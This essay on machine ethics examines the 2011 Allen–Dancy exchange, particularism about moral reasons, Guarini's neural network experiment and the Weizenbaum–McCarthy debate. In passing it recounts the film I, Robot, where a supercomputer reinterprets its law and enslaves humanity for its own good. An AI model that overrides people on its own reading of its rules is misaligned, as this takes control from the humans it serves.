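# Is machine moral judgment only a science-fiction hope? The dispute over what is known about human moral judgment

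## The 2011 exchange between Colin Allen and Jonathan Dancy

Machine ethics studies how machines could take moral considerations into account in their own choices. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) explained in *Why Machine Ethics?* that computer ethics had mostly concerned what people do with their computers, and that the new field extended it to what the machines themselves do. People in the field call a machine that does some moral evaluation itself an artificial moral agent, whether or not it is responsible for what it does. Anyone who wants to build one soon has to ask how people exercise moral judgment, the capacity to tell, case by case, what is right, wrong or called for. It is unclear how much anyone knows about how they do this.

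In December 2011 the philosophers Colin Allen and Jonathan Dancy argued about this in four messages on an online forum. Allen misread Dancy's first message, but the exchange is still a good place to start because the misreading brought out a pessimistic position that neither man held and both had reason to answer.

Allen is a philosopher of cognitive science who has worked mainly on animal minds and artificial intelligence. His biographical sketch, *Colin Allen*, records that he did graduate work in computer science at UCLA alongside his doctorate in philosophy, and that he held a post at Indiana University at the time of the exchange. He had written *Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong* (2009) with Wendell Wallach of Yale's bioethics center. Allen (2010) told an interviewer in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, "I am not an ethicist!" Dancy is an ethicist whose main book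 on particularism is *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). Particularism is the view that moral judgment does not depend on general principles, because a feature that counts for an act in one case may not in another. The University of Reading's *The Influence of Moral Particularism in Law and Ethics* calls Dancy the "father figure" of this view.

### Allen's essay

The exchange began with Allen's column *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011). The New York Times published it on Christmas Day, and it drew 129 comments there, according to *Colin Allen on Moral Machines in the NYTimes* (2012), a post on the Moral Machines blog. Allen began by conceding that machines able to follow moral principles, let alone understand them, seemed very remote. But machines were starting to act around people with little supervision. Google's self-driving cars had by then covered about 200,000 miles, and the company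 estimated that a human co-pilot had to step in about once every 1,000 miles. Allen called this autonomy in the engineer's sense, meaning that the cars chose their routes without anyone supposing they had free will.

He concluded from it that fully human moral agency remained science fiction for now, but that designers could make machines better at adjusting their behaviour to human norms, using technology that already existed or was foreseeable within five to ten years. He also suggested that ethical theory may be to moral agents what physics is to baseball outfielders, who can catch the ball without it, though it may help them work out afterwards what went wrong.

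The National Humanities Center, an American research institute, hosted a discussion of the essay on its forum, On the Human. The forum's page, also titled *The Future of Moral Machines*, preserves the messages.

### The four messages

Dancy objected that Allen, by talking of machines that follow moral principles, had put "a piece of optional theory" into the statement of the task. In his view, people want a machine that responds appropriately to complex and new situations, as a wise or virtuous person would, or at least one that mimics such a person's behaviour. The machine only has to select the right option in each situation. It doesn't need principles, the concept of appropriateness, or the regret that a virtuous person feels about a duty that had to give way.

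Dancy thought even that was asking a great deal, since a slight difference between two situations can make a large difference to how one should respond. He argued, for example, that no general criteria settle whether behaviour was negligent, yet people competent with the concept can tell. He also speculated that connectionist machines (what most people now call neural networks) might learn from previous cases much as children do under guidance. If engineers could then copy the resulting changes from one machine into another, they could transfer practical competence directly, which no human teacher can do.

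The trouble came in his last paragraph, where he wrote that humans have no set of rules for picking the appropriate response, so the question of how to design a machine that follows those rules does not arise. He added that this was just as well, "since we have absolutely no idea how to do that," and then wrote, "My thought is that we should not be trying."

Dancy's "that" could refer to building a machine that follows rules of this sort. It could also refer to building one that responds well to subtly different situations, which he had described earlier in the same paragraph as the better way to conceive of the problem. Allen read it the second way.

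Allen's reply was friendly, and he mostly agreed with Dancy. He quoted two sentences that had been cut from his essay during editing. In them he had suggested that ethical theories mainly identify dimensions along which people can evaluate actions afterwards, and had admitted some sympathy with particularism. He regarded a goal such as maximizing overall welfare as a rule of thumb, a consideration that had mattered in other cases and might matter in the present one. He also agreed that no higher principle settles conflicts between such rules.

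Allen wrote that if Dancy was right that we have no clue how to produce machines with subtle judgment, then anyone who urged the attempt would be voicing no more than "a science fiction hope". But he disagreed with such a pessimistic view of what we know about human judgment, and with an all-or-nothing view of what people could want and expect from current or imminent technology. Even if nobody should be trying for full moral agency, he would need a much more detailed case about the risks before he gave up on something more limited.

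Dancy replied that he had meant we have no idea how to construct machines that follow moral principles "in the right sort of way", not, as Allen had reported, that we have no idea how to construct machines with subtle judgment. "My remark was about how to conceive of the task," he explained, and if we conceived of it wrongly, we would be attempting the impossible.

Allen conceded at once: "I definitely mistook the point of your original final paragraph." But he still considered it a practical and empirical question how far a more rule-bound system might get. He thought an imperfect method might still produce something serviceable, since Go programs already played at a strong amateur level, though not yet like the best humans. In his closing remarks to the forum, he cited the misreading again as proof that he could not claim always to understand people correctly.

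### Three claims that the exchange runs together

It helps to write out separately what Allen thought he was answering:

- We know nothing useful about human moral judgment.
- If we know nothing useful about it, trying to build it into machines expresses only a hope.
- We should not try.

Allen explicitly accepted the conditional in the middle but denied that we know nothing useful. Dancy never said that we know nothing useful, and his correction shows that he had not meant to. Allen attributed this thorough pessimism to him because of an ambiguous pronoun. That does not make the position silly, and others have defended similar views, but it would be a mistake to cite Dancy's message as a statement of it.

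Dancy did say that we should not be trying, but by his own account he meant that we should not try to build rule-followers, because human competence does not consist in following rules. This leaves open whether anyone should try to build a machine that learns from cases, and his remarks about connectionist machines suggest that he was at least curious. He was not promising anything, though. He denied having said that we have no idea, which is much weaker than saying that we have one.

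If we know nothing useful about human moral judgment, then by Allen's conditional the project rests on hope. But people sometimes have good reason to work on a hope, so concluding that they should stop requires a further premise about cost or danger. One could also conclude from the risks alone that we should not try, without claiming ignorance. Allen's demand for a detailed case about risk shows that he saw this second argument.

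Allen's argument also has a gap. Rejecting the claim that we know nothing about human moral judgment removes one reason for calling the project a mere hope, but it does not show that the project is more than that, because what we know may still be far too little. To show that it is, Allen needed positive evidence that we know enough for some particular machine, and in the exchange itself he only pointed to such evidence.

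Allen also moved, within a few lines, from a question about engineering to one about psychology, or perhaps ethics. He attributed to Dancy the view that nobody has any idea how to produce machines with subtle judgment, but replied that he was less pessimistic about "what we know about human judgment". That reply answers the charge only if knowledge of the human capacity is what one needs to build the artificial one. Allen may well have believed that. Dancy's picture of a machine that learns as a child does puts it in doubt, because parents bring up decent children without a theory of how moral judgment works.

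### Operational, functional and full morality

Allen's complaint about an all-or-nothing view depends on a distinction of levels that he and Wallach had drawn in their book.

In operational morality, the designers fix all the moral safeguards. The essay's example is a breathalyser wired between a car's key and its ignition. An engineer has decided in advance that nobody above a certain blood alcohol level may start the car. The device cannot distinguish between a driver who merely wants to get home and one who had a couple of drinks with dinner and now has a four-year-old in the back seat who urgently needs medical care.

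Functional morality is a machine's own limited ability to detect morally relevant features and respond to them. Allen imagined a car that detects that it has been parked outside a bar, asks the driver for proof of sobriety, and estimates the likelihood of an accident from live traffic data and actuarial tables. The driver could override the car, and a recorder like an aircraft's black box would log that a person had taken responsibility. Allen admitted that the estimate "only defers the ethical question" of how to weigh the danger on the road against the child's need. Unlike the breathalyser, the car can detect some of what matters morally, but it leaves this weighing, the hardest part of the judgment, to the driver.

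Full moral agency is the kind an ordinary human adult has, which includes responsibility for one's acts. Allen told the forum he was confident that no machine would have it within five to ten years, but he made no prediction beyond that.

Wallach explained the levels to Yale Scientific using two scales: autonomy, or what a device has the power to do, and ethical sensitivity, or what information it can use in deciding. A hammer has neither, while a thermostat has a little of both, if sensitivity to temperature counts. The magazine's example of operational morality is a robot that looks after elderly people and has a patient who refuses to take medication. The situation is morally serious, but the designers can foresee it and program the response. A machine reaches functional morality when it has to evaluate options that its designers did not settle beforehand. The boundary is soft, and Allen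 had said in 2010 that he and Wallach did not intend hard and fast distinctions.

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, had a different classification, and writers on the subject often use the two side by side. In Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) the weakest kind is the ethical impact agent, which is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, even a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Above it Moor placed three more:

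- Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design. A cash machine that must pay out the right amount, and that limits daily withdrawals, is one.
- Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and determine what to do. Moor's hypothetical case is a robot that distributes help after a hurricane and has to decide whom to help first.
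- Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things) and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard example.

Moor wanted the field to aim at explicit agents. He thought that full agents were too high a target, at least for now, and that to stop at implicit ones was "to be content with too little".

Moor's implicit agents correspond fairly well to operational morality. His explicit agents correspond less well to functional morality, and the difference concerns exactly the point Dancy pressed. Moor described an explicit agent as one that has general principles or rules of conduct, which it adjusts or interprets to fit the situation. This is close to the assumption Dancy wanted to remove from the problem. Moor did allow that a machine might acquire its ethical insight by training a neural network, and an earlier version of the classification,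 in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007), has the looser wording that an explicit agent will have such principles "or at least act as if it had". A network that had learned from thousands of cases and contained no stated principle could clearly have functional morality in Allen's sense. Whether Moor should count it as an explicit agent depends on how loosely one reads "as if".

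This has become a practical difficulty. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, argues that older criteria for artificial moral agents often assumed a transparent design, whereas large language models have opaque internal states and outputs that vary by chance. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, still uses the older vocabulary, drawing on Wallach and Allen's notion of functional morality to call machines of the limited kind "functionally moral systems". Graff thinks such systems may be feasible in restricted domains of public morality, even though full moral competence is unlikely.

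### What kind of knowledge is in question

"What we know about human judgment" can mean at least three things, and Allen did not say which he had in mind.

Predictive knowledge is the ability to say in advance what moral judgments people will make. Wallach's *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009) gives the most familiar example. A train is about to kill five workers, and a signalman can switch it to a track where it will kill one. Most people say they would switch it. In a variant, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the train's path, and only a small percentage say they would push him. Anyone who has read the surveys can predict both results for the next group of respondents.

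Explanatory knowledge is knowing how people reach their judgments. The forecast about the bridge does not provide it. The choice in both cases is between five lives and one, so people are evidently not just counting lives, but there are many possible explanations of what they are doing instead. Wallach wrote that combining a robot's modules into a system that behaves safely and honours human values would take a better understanding of the "mental mechanics" of ethical decisions than anyone then had.

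Normative knowledge is knowing which judgments are correct. Wallach recalls David Hume's warning against deriving an ought from an is, which some moral philosophers take to mean that how people actually decide cannot settle what is right. We could predict perfectly what most people will say about the man on the bridge and still not know whether they are right. People can also have normative knowledge without much explanation behind it. Allen pointed out in 2010 that utilitarians, Kantians, Christians and Buddhists can all agree that it is bad to stab the stranger in the next seat on the train, and they do not need a shared psychology to do so.

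The same interview shows that Allen was claiming little when he rejected the pessimistic view a year later. He said there that many limitations of artificial systems come from our not really understanding, scientifically or humanistically, what makes us moral agents: "Lots of theories, no consensus." He had therefore conceded, before Dancy wrote to him, that we lack most of the explanatory knowledge, and he still thought so in 2022. In the Carnegie Council's *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines?* he described himself as more optimistic than Wallach about what machines could eventually do, but granted that nobody understood the higher capacities well enough to implement them. His denial that we have no clue must therefore rest on the other two kinds of knowledge, or on partial explanations that are good enough for a limited system, meaning one that makes moral evaluations only within a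 stated domain or under stated constraints.

Dancy's position also looks different once we distinguish the kinds of knowledge. When he says that competent people can tell negligence case by case, he credits them with normative knowledge, but he denies that it takes the form of rules that someone could write down and give to a machine. His standard for success is also normative, since he wants the machine to respond as the wise and virtuous would. Allen's stated aim in the essay, adjusting machines to human norms, is easier to satisfy, at least if "norms" means what people around the machine expect of it. Good predictions of ordinary verdicts would go a long way towards that aim, but they would meet Dancy's standard only if ordinary people are wise or someone can say whose verdicts to copy.

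That last problem had already arisen in the one piece of engineering that Allen cited to Dancy. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Anderson had used machine reasoning to infer, from judgments about problems in medical ethics, how ethical experts weigh prima facie duties, which hold unless a weightier duty overrides them in the case at hand. Allen thought the method was an interesting way to approximate the subtler assessments that people make, but he had several concerns, including that it represented the dilemmas rather thinly and its notion of an ethical expert.

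## Dancy's view: judgment does not run on principles

The Andersons' program worked out how experts weigh duties against one another. It rested on the assumption that a duty counts in the same direction wherever it applies. Allen's concerns were not about this assumption, but Dancy thinks it is false.

W. D. Ross, the British philosopher who introduced prima facie duties in 1930, did not think that morality was a set of absolute principles, on which every action of a certain type is wrong whatever else can be said for it. If two absolute principles ever conflict, one of them must be false, so a morality made up of them would have no room for real dilemmas. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, Dancy describes Ross's alternative as a set of contributory principles. One such principle is that breaking a promise always counts against an action, although other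 facts may count for more. Dancy agrees with Ross that many different features of a situation can matter, but he does not accept that a feature such as breaking a promise always counts the same way.

### Holism about reasons

Suppose Ann has borrowed a book from Ben. Normally this gives her a reason to return it to him. But Dancy thinks that if Ben stole the book from the library, borrowing it from him gives Ann no reason at all to return it to him. The example comes from Dancy's *Moral Reasons* (1993). Berker (2013) discusses it alongside several others in *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons*, a handout for a Harvard philosophy class.

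A follower of Ross would say instead that Ann still has some reason to return the book to Ben, but that the library has a stronger claim. Ann should do the same thing on either description, so it is hard to choose between them. Dancy's remark to Allen about regret suggests a way to choose. If virtuous people regret not fulfilling a duty that was outweighed, and Ann feels no regret about Ben when she returns the book to the library, then perhaps she had no duty to Ben. This is not conclusive, because a very weak duty might leave too little regret to notice.

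Dancy calls the general doctrine the holism of reasons. It holds that a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason on the other side. He separates a reason from the conditions under which it is one. The fact that Ann borrowed the book favours returning it, while Ben's theft is a disabler, a fact that stops another fact from being a reason. An enabler makes it possible for another fact to be a reason, and an intensifier makes an existing reason stronger. If someone is in trouble, for example, the fact that nobody else is around may intensify Ann's reason to help.

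The same fact can also be a reason for something in one case and against it in another. If something looks red to Ann, that is normally a reason for her to believe that it is red. If she knows she has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe that it is blue. Dancy insists that her usual reason is then gone, not merely outweighed. Similarly, the fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it for someone protesting against a law that intrudes on private life. Ross thought that a promise always gives one some reason to keep it. Dancy challenges this with the case of someone who has promised not to keep their next three promises.

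Berker says that since about 2000 Dancy has relied less on moral examples and more on a comparison with other kinds of reasons. Dancy argues that reasons for belief, ordinary practical reasons and aesthetic reasons all vary with context, and that it would be strange if moral reasons alone had a different logic, especially as nobody has managed to say which reasons are the moral ones. Berker doubts that everyone accepts that these other reasons vary with context. Some epistemologists would say that the drug gives Ann a second, stronger reason and leaves the first in place. It is also much more controversial whether such a reversal could happen to whatever supports the belief that 1 + 2 = 3.

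### From holism to judgment without principles

Holism is a claim about reasons, and by itself it implies nothing about how people judge. Berker sets out the rest of the argument in terms of three levels of fact. Ordinary facts about an action determine the reasons for and against it, and those reasons together determine whether it is right. Dancy argues that nobody can codify either of these connections. Berker has argued elsewhere that this goes too far, because if nobody can state how reasons combine, it is unclear what it means for one of them to "count in favour" of anything.

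Dancy first concluded that there are no substantial, finite, exceptionless moral principles, or at least that we should not expect any. He later preferred the more careful claim that moral thought does not depend on a suitable supply of principles. A single good principle would refute the claim that there are none, but the later claim could be true even if there were several, as long as a competent judge could have managed without them. In his encyclopedia entry he calls principles "at best crutches" and warns that they can lead people into error. Someone who reasons that a feature must matter in one case because it mattered in another will sometimes be wrong.

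Dancy compares what an experienced judge knows to knowing the word "and". Someone who had learned only that "and" joins two statements would be baffled by "two and two make four", or by a parent who finds a child downstairs at night and asks, "And what do you think you are doing?" Competent speakers know a range of uses for the word, and Dancy sees no need for a core meaning behind them all. In the same way, someone who understands what it is to be considerate knows the sorts of difference considerateness can make, and can see that it is no reason to wipe a torturer's brow. Such a person learns from earlier cases what to look out for, but those cases don't determine the answer in a new one.

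On the forum, Dancy used negligence as his example of this competence. He pointed out that the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, leaves it to the jury to decide whether behaviour was negligent. Two more decisions follow, about whether the negligence was culpable and what response is appropriate, and Dancy held that there are no rules for any of the three. The example is a good one because courts rely on this kind of judgment for serious decisions. The Restatement does give jurors factors to consider, including how likely and how severe the harm was and how burdensome it would have been to prevent, but it gives no formula for combining them. Dancy could accept the list as a set of reminders, and Allen would probably call its items rules of thumb.

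John McDowell, who tends not to call himself a particularist, reached a similar view by drawing on Aristotle and Wittgenstein. *Virtue and Reason* (1979) argues that nobody can codify a virtuous person's outlook. Aristotle had said that moral generalizations hold only for the most part. McDowell thought that however carefully someone drew up a code of conduct, applying it mechanically would sometimes strike that same person as wrong. He says that one knows what to do by being a person "who sees situations in a certain distinctive way" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, 2016).

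An obvious objection is that, without a rule, it is a mystery how anyone judges consistently from one case to the next. McDowell answered that rules do not remove the mystery. In Wittgenstein's example, a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2, and the pupil writes 996, 998, 1000, then 1004 and 1008, believing that he is going on in the same way. The teacher can add a rule about how to apply the first rule, but the pupil can misread that one too. If adding 2 is still a rational activity, then rationality cannot require a rule that applies itself, and it is unfair to demand one from virtuous people. But this argument is too broad, because if it works at all, it works for every concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kantians could "sleep easily" if their basic principle turned out to have the same status as a basic rule of logic.

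### The generalist replies

Generalists hold that moral judgment depends on principles. Some of them reject Dancy's examples. Dancy says when a little boy squashes worms for fun, the pleasure is a reason against doing it. A utilitarian who thinks pleasure always counts in favour will disagree, and will explain our distaste as a judgment about the boy rather than the act. Berker thinks this reply is plausible for only a few of the cases.

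A better reply to the stolen-book example is that Dancy has described only part of the reason. Ann's full reason to return the book was that she had borrowed it from Ben and he rightfully owned it, which is a reason to return a book whenever it is true. Likewise, the full reason for keeping a promise is that one made it freely. A principle can therefore include its own exceptions. This reply challenges holism itself, because the full reason never stops being a reason for the act or becomes a reason against it.

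Dancy answers that the completed reason is not really a reason. Ann's promise counts in favour of keeping her word, but the fact that nobody forced her to make it is only an enabler, which allows the promise to count. He also argues that the list of conditions will keep growing until the principle is useless to anyone trying to decide. Berker replies that it is hard to think of more than three or four such conditions for any of Dancy's cases. The length of the list matters much more to someone writing a program than whether its items are reasons or enablers, because an engineer can write down four conditions either way.

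In *Ethics without reasons?*, Crisp (2007) argues that the reasons in Dancy's examples are not ultimate. There may be more basic reasons that never vary, and Crisp finds it hard to deny that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an action. This objection challenges the claim that every reason can vary. But Dancy can accept a few invariant reasons, because in his later formulation he denies only that moral thought depends on them. To undermine that formulation, a generalist has to show that the variable reasons depend on the invariant ones.

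Other generalists accept holism but deny that it rules out principles. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, and separately Pekka Väyrynen, point out that reasons might vary in a pattern that someone could write down. On one reading of Kant, for example, a principle governs how a reason varies: the fact that an action would make someone happy counts in its favour when the happiness is consistent with the moral law, and not otherwise. Dancy responded that if holism is true, any such principles would be "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge replied that this depends on what goodness is, and that holism does not settle it. They seem to be right about the logic. Holism shows that principles need conditions, but Dancy needs a separate argument that the conditions are unmanageable.

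Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith attacked the conclusion directly, starting from the fact that people learn moral words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* sets out their argument. The number of possible right actions is unlimited and a learner meets only a few, yet ordinary people can apply the word "right" to new cases. They could not do this unless right actions had something in common that a learner could pick up, and a statement of that common feature would be a moral principle.

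Dancy replied with the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's theory of prototypes. People learn the word "bird" from typical properties such as flying and having feathers, and they count a penguin as a bird because it has enough of them, even though no single property belongs to every bird. Perhaps they learn "right" in the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that the analogy does not prove that "right" is like "bird". Resemblance to a prototype is also still a kind of pattern, although perhaps not one that can be stated in a sentence.

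Allen's more modest reply was that rules of thumb might be enough for a serviceable machine, even though he had sided with Dancy about general principles. Utilitarians commonly distinguish principles that are standards, which explain why an action is right, from those that are guides, which help people choose, and this distinction helps to explain how Allen could hold both views. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success on the stock market is, but "have a diversified portfolio" is more useful advice. Dancy argues mainly against standards, whereas a machine needs a guide. Allen could therefore accept most of particularism and still reject the practical inference that rule-bound machines are a waste of effort.

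He has a point, but rules of thumb are riskier for a machine than for a person. A person can check whether the usual consideration matters in a particular case. A machine that cannot check has to assume that it does, which is the mistake Dancy warned against. The harm this does will depend on how often exceptions come up where the machine is used.

### Networks that learn from cases

Particularism therefore counts against top-down design, in which engineers build moral behaviour from stated principles, but not against bottom-up design, in which a machine learns from examples. In a 1999 reply to Jackson, Pettit and Smith, Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral rules. When he raised the idea again on the forum, Allen pointed out that *Moral Machines* had discussed it with approval.

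Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, tested the suggestion. He explained in *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011) that he wanted to understand human ethical reasoning better, not to give robots ethical sensitivity.

Guarini's Moral Case Classifier is a tiny network with 8 input units, 24 hidden units, 1 output unit, and 24 context units that serve as a working memory. In every case, either Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, and there are six possible motives and eight possible consequences. The network receives the description one phrase at a time and learns to output 1 for permissible actions and −1 for impermissible ones. Training went much better when the network had to classify the unfinished description at each stage. Some networks that had failed to learn from verdicts on whole cases could learn this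 way.

In the version he described in 2013, Guarini used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing. Some of these cases follow a thought experiment that Judith Jarvis Thomson published in 1971. You wake up to find that kidnappers have connected you to a famous violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson argued that if you may disconnect yourself, abortion is permissible when the pregnancy results from rape. Guarini trained the network to classify letting someone die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, and killing for the same purpose as impermissible. The training set had four cases of each kind. The test set had 33 of each, and the network classified all 66 in line with its training.

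The network classified the bare case "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible, although nobody had given it a rule about killing and its training had not included that case. Guarini then replaced the verb with an input the network had never seen, so that Jill did something unspecified to Jack and gained freedom from a burden. The network classified this case as permissible. He inferred that killing counted against an action and freedom from a burden counted for it, even when a case included both.

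He also looked at how the hidden units represented the cases. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents moved a case towards one end of the main dimension, and self-defence and the relief of extreme suffering moved it towards the other. By one statistical measure of similarity, a case of killing to escape a burden was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, although the network finally classified it as impermissible. People who find Thomson's analogy appealing but reject her conclusion are in a similar position. Guarini's explanation of the network's result was that killing and freedom count in the same directions at both stages of processing, but with different strengths.

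He concluded that contributory standards, each with a fixed direction but a variable strength, usefully describe the network. This puts the network closer to Ross's view than to Dancy's. He had already questioned in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010) whether neural networks support Dancy's form of particularism. He argues more generally that if features had no tendency outside their context, nothing learned from one case would carry over to the next, and a learner would have to store every verdict separately. Dancy avoids this problem by allowing a feature to have a default direction that context can reverse.

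Guarini thinks reversals are less common than Dancy supposes. Suppose a large man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, with many people trapped behind him. Killing him to save them seems morally more like gravely wounding him than like asking him to push a little harder. This is much easier to explain if the objection to killing remains but is outweighed than if saving lives cancels it.

The experiment is weaker evidence against Dancy than the argument about the cave. A network learns whatever pattern is in the verdicts its trainer supplies. If killing never counted in favour of an action in Guarini's cases, the network could not have learned from them that a feature can count for an action in one case and against it in another. The cases also involved only two people, two acts and fourteen motives and consequences, which leaves out most of the variety that impressed Dancy. But Guarini showed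 that a machine can learn a small part of moral classification from examples, without anyone stating a moral rule, and that a researcher may be able to find something like a rule in the machine afterwards. Far larger trained systems now exist, but they are much harder to analyse in this way.

### How strictly to read a moral word

Engineers who write principles for a machine must also decide how it should interpret the words in them. Arvan argues in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* that existing approaches all get this wrong, because they make the machine interpret moral terms too strictly or too flexibly, or leave it to learn the terms from human behaviour, with unpredictable results.

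Programmers might turn Kant's demand that we treat people as ends into a strict ban on physically harming anyone who is not harming someone else. The machine would then apply that ban in every case. Arvan illustrates the danger with the film *I, Robot* (2004), in which a robot at a car crash rescues a detective instead of a child because the child's chance of survival is slightly lower. Arvan thinks any principle, not just this robot's, would cause similar trouble if a machine interpreted it so rigidly, because people do not understand moral terms rigidly.

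A machine with more freedom to interpret a principle may adopt a reading that nobody wanted. Philosophers have read Kant's formula as requiring people's actual consent, their possible consent, or their rational agreement from an impartial standpoint. In the same film, a supercomputer decides that the law against harming a human being means it must protect humanity, and it orders a robot army to enslave everyone for their own good. If the machine learned from what people do instead, nobody would have to choose a definition. But people steal and murder, and Arvan expects a more capable machine to reproduce these failings on a larger scale.

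The difficulty with written principles is real, even though scenes from a film are not evidence about real machines. McDowell had already pointed out that a rule does not determine how it should be read. Arvan's objection to learning has less force against Dancy, who said that machines might learn as children do "under guidance". Parents correct children rather than just leaving them to copy whatever adults do. Guarini's network likewise learned from verdicts on actions, not from a record of how people behave. A machine taught this way need not learn that theft is acceptable because it is common, although someone still has to decide whose verdicts are good enough to teach.

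Arvan proposes that people settle what moral terms require by imagining different pasts and futures and then negotiating with one another. He also proposes that machines could learn to do this more reliably than we do. His proposal would require much explanatory knowledge, since it depends on his account of human psychology being correct.

### Right verdicts without the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, defend the widespread aversion to autonomous weapons with two objections. The first starts from the claim, shared by Dancy and McDowell, that no list of rules can capture moral judgment. They argue that judgment therefore requires something more, such as moral imagination or the ability to perceive certain facts as moral considerations, which they hold no machine could have.

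The failure of rules to capture moral judgment does not by itself show that machines cannot judge. As Guarini points out, the rules a neural network runs on, such as the equation that sets how strongly each unit responds, are not moral rules. Someone could agree with McDowell that morality cannot be codified and still expect a trained network to reach good verdicts. Purves and colleagues therefore need their further claim that machines lack the necessary abilities, which particularism does not establish.

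In their second objection, they grant that a machine's decisions might be as good as a person's, or better, but argue that it could not make them for the right reasons. They ask us to imagine a racist who joins the army in a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity. He follows the laws of war and attacks only legitimate targets, yet something is seriously wrong with what he does. A machine would not hate anyone, but it would not be moved by the justice of the cause either. If it matters morally that those who kill in war do so for good reasons, then there is a moral reason not to hand the decision to a machine, even one that chooses its targets perfectly.

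This argument may rule out too much. A driverless car does not brake for a child out of concern for the child, and hardly anyone would refuse to use the car for that reason. One can reply that killing is different, or that the lack of concern is a drawback in both cases but safer roads outweigh it. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, later considered the wider range of decisions that people may hand over to robots, including how to distribute benefits and burdens. They found it plausible that robots will lack capacities such as empathy, which seem indispensable when humans make moral decisions.

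A machine could meet Dancy's standard by mimicking the wise and virtuous, without acting for any reasons of its own. Even if it met that standard, the second objection might persuade someone not to give it a weapon.

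## The argument that we should not build what we do not understand

Purves and colleagues objected to handing over particular decisions, above all decisions to kill. Other writers have a more general worry. They think that nobody understands moral judgment well enough to build it, and that people should therefore stop trying, or at least stop selling the results. Allen's conditional, that an attempt made in complete ignorance expresses only a hope, does not get them that far, so they need a further argument. Hardly anyone sets it out in full, but it goes roughly like this:

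1. To build a machine that has moral judgment, we must understand moral judgment.
2. We do not understand it.
3. So whatever we build will only resemble moral judgment.
4. Relying on something that only resembles moral judgment is wrong or dangerous.
5. So we should not build it.

Taken alone, the first two claims imply only that we cannot build a machine with moral judgment. Banning such a machine would be as pointless as banning perpetual motion machines. But if the claim about resemblance is also true, the attempt will produce a machine that talks and acts enough like a moral judge for people to treat it as one, so a ban would have a purpose.

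The "it" in the conclusion therefore refers to the imitation, whereas the first two claims are about moral judgment itself. Ignorance might explain why we would end up with an imitation, but it does not explain what is wrong with having one. The claim about resemblance also does not quite follow from the two before it, since someone who tries to build a thing without understanding it may produce an obvious failure. The argument also assumes that engineers can copy the outward appearance of moral judgment without the rest.

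### Correct decisions on the wrong basis

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, created ELIZA, a simple chatbot that could play the part of a psychotherapist. He was disturbed by how easily users took it to be intelligent. According to The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*, some of his colleagues predicted cheap automated therapy for everyone, and the astronomer Carl Sagan believed it too. Weizenbaum replied in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that since we have no way of making computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom."

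In the passage this argument comes from, which Berry (2024) quotes in *Judging Computation*, Weizenbaum conceded that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments. He thought some of these might even be correct, but that a computer would reach them "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". So he was not mainly afraid of wrong answers, and his argument seems to rest on more than ignorance, which would stop justifying the restriction once someone found out how to make computers wise. Elsewhere in his book he denied that "judgment" was the proper word for a result that a machine reached by logic alone.

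John McCarthy, who led artificial intelligence research at Stanford, reviewed the book and took Weizenbaum to mean that computers could never reason as powerfully as humans. Weizenbaum (1976) denied this in *A Response to John McCarthy*. He saw no limit in principle to how intelligent a computer might become, and he thought it wrong to conclude from our present ignorance that computers cannot do something. He was cautious because a computer learns from its experience of the world, which must differ from a human's, so its intelligence would always be alien to ours over a certain range of human affairs.

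No discovery about human moral judgment would change that. Weizenbaum seems to have relied mostly on this argument, and less on the one that holds only while we do not understand such judgment.

McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, offered the counterexample of people who are deaf and blind from an early age. Their experience is very unusual, yet they develop views of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. This shows that a mind can develop from different evidence without becoming alien. But such people still have human bodies, needs and families, so the example doesn't show how a mind without these would develop.

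They also disagreed about therapy. Weizenbaum opposed psychotherapy by machine even if it "cured" people, since lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders. He feared that patients would come to regard themselves as mere objects. McCarthy preferred to say that a lobotomy is no cure if it destroys essential parts of the personality, so that this harm counts among the results by which the treatment is judged. He asked whether it was immoral to try to write a program that gives psychiatric treatment, assuming the precautions customary in medicine for testing efficacy and side effects. But he also thought that work on a computer psychotherapist was "premature until a better understanding of mental process is achieved." Here McCarthy, the defender of artificial intelligence, was the one who appealed to a lack of understanding, though only as a reason to wait.

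McCarthy's tests would reveal bad outcomes, including bad effects on how patients see themselves, but they would not address Weizenbaum's complaint about the bases on which machines decide. A guilty defendant can still reasonably object to being convicted because the judge dislikes his face. However, Weizenbaum called these bases "always and necessarily" unacceptable, and he could not have known what bases later machines would use. He needs a further argument to show that every one of those bases is as unacceptable as the judge's dislike.

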